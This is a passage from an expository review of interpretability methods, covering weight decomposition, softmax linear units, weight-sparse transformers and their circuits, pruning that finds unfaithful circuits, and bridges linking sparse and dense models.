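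ASPD therefore solves part of the joint problem by assuming that features and weight components match one to one. This is reasonable for a matrix that handles each feature separately. If a matrix uses only the sum of ten features, one component is enough to describe it, but ASPD may give each feature its own. Cao and colleagues also assume that features the matrix ignores will end up with very small components. The loss pushes these components to be small where they would add errors to the output, but it doesn't measure whether the features are the ones the matrix distinguishes.

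### Short descriptions of weights

Rank-one components are not always whole mechanisms. A mechanism may need several of them, sometimes in different matrices, so VPD has an optional step that groups components which tend to be important together. It compares groupings by their description length:

cost = sum over groups i of s_i × (log₂ k + α × rank_i)

Here s_i is how often group i is important, k is the number of groups, and rank_i is roughly the number of components in it. The logarithm is the information needed to name a group, and the second part is the information needed to describe its contents. Merging two components removes one name from the description whenever both are important, but adds unnecessary contents whenever only one is.

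Suppose there are 10,000 groups and two equally common components. If each component is important in half of the cases where the other is, merging them shortens the description only when α is below about 6.6. If the overlap is 90%, the limit is about 60. The size of a unit depends on how often its parts occur together, as with "watermelon" in de Marcken's dictionary, but here it also depends on α, which the researcher chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret single components.

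A more basic difficulty is that a short description of the weights isn't necessarily a short description of the computation. Suppose two components supply the numbers a and b to the next layer. If the numbers go to separate neurons, the outputs are max(0, a) and max(0, b), and one can explain each component without the other. If they go to the same neuron, the output is max(0, a + b), so the effect of a depends on b. When a is 1, for example, the neuron outputs 1 if b is 0, but 0 if b is −1. The description of the weights has two components in both cases, but the second computation takes more explaining.

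Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for what they want. Their circuits show how strongly one component influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so you can't calculate the network's output from the circuit alone. In a preliminary test, components interacted at the neurons in simpler ways than they might have, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

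Braun and colleagues point out that the same computation can have a higher total rank if a network spreads it over two layers instead of one. A method that penalises rank may then treat the two-layer version as more complicated, even though both versions do the same thing.

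## Networks trained to have separable parts

Researchers can try to keep a neural network's units apart by changing its design or training. Printed forms do something similar for handwriting, often by providing a box for each letter. The writer then does the segmenting, and a program can recognise the letters one at a time without running into Sayre's paradox. But boxes slow the writer down, and they don't help with a page already filled with joined writing.

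### Softmax linear units

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the non-linear step in a transformer's MLPs. The usual step acts on each neuron separately. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, so it hardly changes the values (4, 0, 0, 0) but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of their size. This favors representing a property with one neuron instead of spreading it over many.

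The researchers then spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model it came from. They looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the neuron's strongest activations. The share of neurons with such a rule rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in a 64-layer model.

SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations after SoLU, removed this penalty. But rescaling also enlarges the weak activations that SoLU has just shrunk. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", yet after rescaling, many of its weaker activations were unrelated to either word. This was an informal check of one neuron, but it suggests that the network still spread other features over many neurons, where they were even harder to find. Elhage and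 colleagues later lost confidence in their measure because a neuron's strongest activations don't show what it does when it is weakly active.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in Python code, allowing each neuron only a few connections. This makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

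After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls gradually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. A milder limit on activations leaves about a quarter of them non-zero.

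In such a network, the nodes of a circuit are individual neurons and channels, where a channel is one coordinate of the residual stream or of an attention head's vectors. Each non-zero weight between two nodes is an edge. Because these are the network's own parts, there is no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. A pruning program then learns which switches to leave on by minimising:

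loss = task loss + c × number of nodes left on

Here c sets the penalty for each node. A switch has no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well. In a further check, switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

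### How one model closes a string

A Python string can begin with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP computes two values. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string has to close, an attention head in a later layer looks for the position with the highest detector value and copies the other value from there.
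3. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

Suppose the detector is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at four other positions. Attention is proportional to the exponential of these numbers, so the opening mark gets 403/407 of the attention, or 99%. If the other value is 1 or −1 at the mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.99 or −0.99.

The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by reading the weights, without starting from a task. That would be progress on the circularity, because researchers could see both the units and the connections before guessing what the network does.

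The researchers are less optimistic about a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the output of a bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and a later attention head checks whether the average is high enough. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and some parts they left out of their account have another 1,217.

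This circuit led to the surprising prediction that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, but if the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should treat it as flat. Long lists caused this mistake in the full model, before any pruning, and in dense models of similar ability.

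### The cost in compute and capability

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but slow at picking out scattered ones, and Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not eliminate the difference. They expect weight-sparse models will never match the most capable models.

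For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves this trade-off, but the method has not yet kept circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. In harder tasks, a concept is often still spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

Limiting the activations may take fewer resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time, and the weights are not limited. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron would be active on a new text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The dense model reached that loss with an eighth as many neurons. Both models had five layers and were trained on simple children's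 stories, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger models.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Even when a network has separable parts, researchers still need a method for finding which parts do what. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) describes similar models trained on short stories and mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and on a third task two of them did. But the pruned circuits often misrepresented the models they came from.

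The clearest example uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can get the pronoun right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules agree when the two people differ in gender, as they did in all the sentences used for pruning. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits used only the second rule and got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

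Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model continues a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". In other circuits, pruning changed what nodes represented. For example, one node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

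Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Part of the problem may come from setting the switched-off nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which Drori now thinks might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun. Layer normalisation also contributes. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the final normalisation scales up whatever is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Keeping the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, but improved the results on same-gender sentences in only one of two models.

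A commenter who works on parameter decomposition points out that a search over many nodes can remove sets whose effects cancel out. The commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which of the unwanted nodes to remove, as VPD does with weight components. No one seems to have repeated the comparison of sparse and dense circuits under that test. Until someone does, the 16-fold difference is good evidence that a small part of a sparse model can do the task, but weaker evidence that the model does it that way.

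Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight, find the places in ordinary text where the predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and restoring it only everywhere else recovers no more than a quarter. The table shows how many non-zero MLP weights had a rule that reliably passed this test on new text.

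| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained by Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, also dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, although most of the weights still have no such rule. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. In one case they divided a unit further, because a neuron that responds to numbers had nine incoming weights with separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The low figures for dense models show that single weights are poor units there, as expected when thousands of weights contribute to each computation, but they don't show that dense models have no readable units.

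### From a sparse network to a dense one

Understanding a sparse network would help us understand a dense one if both used the same units, but it is not known whether they do, even when they learn from the same text and predict it equally well. If two networks computed XOR by different algorithms, for example, reading the weights of one would give the wrong account of the other.

There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work similarly. Gao and colleagues found that they have trouble with largely the same tokens, and that the overlap is about as large as between two dense models trained from different seeds. The failure on long lists is more specific evidence, and it suggests that dense models also average over brackets. But both findings concern outputs, so a dense model could still compute the same average with quite different units, or fail on long lists for another reason.

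*Sparse Transformer* shows how a dense network can mix known units together. Researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse MLPs, which had 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined units for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. This supports superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. But the researchers could identify the mixtures only because they had the sparse original to compare with. An ordinary language model has no such original, and it may not have a sparse equivalent that researchers could recover.

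For that reason, Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model to match a particular dense one. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside the group accepts to get clean circuits. "Bridges" connect the two models before every attention and MLP layer. Each has an encoder that translates the dense model's activation into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates it back. Training penalises translation errors. It also switches from one model to the other partway through a forward pass, as Hu and colleagues did with transcoders, and penalises any resulting change from the dense model's predictions.

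Each encoder works like the encoder of an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Bridges come close to joint inference because training searches for units in the dense network and sparse connections among them at the same time. For the neuron that responds to red, a limit on connections would favour "red" over the two combinations.

The tests so far are small. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to translate the change to a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results show that the translated directions influence the dense model as expected, but dormant pathways can produce the same result. Each sparse layer can also match the dense layer by a different mechanism,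 as a transcoder can.

Bridges also take a lot of compute, because they require a sparse model as capable as the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this by covering only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals. Others try to do without a sparse model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents. If so, some circuits may be small enough to study without retraining the model, though they can still include neurons that do several jobs.

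In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite an existing weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. The method needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD needed for equally accurate replacements, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer connections. It worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. But it searches for units that read or write only a few coordinates of the residual stream, and in a dense network those coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged, yet the method would probably find different units. The coordinates are not arbitrary in a weight-sparse network, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights non-zero.
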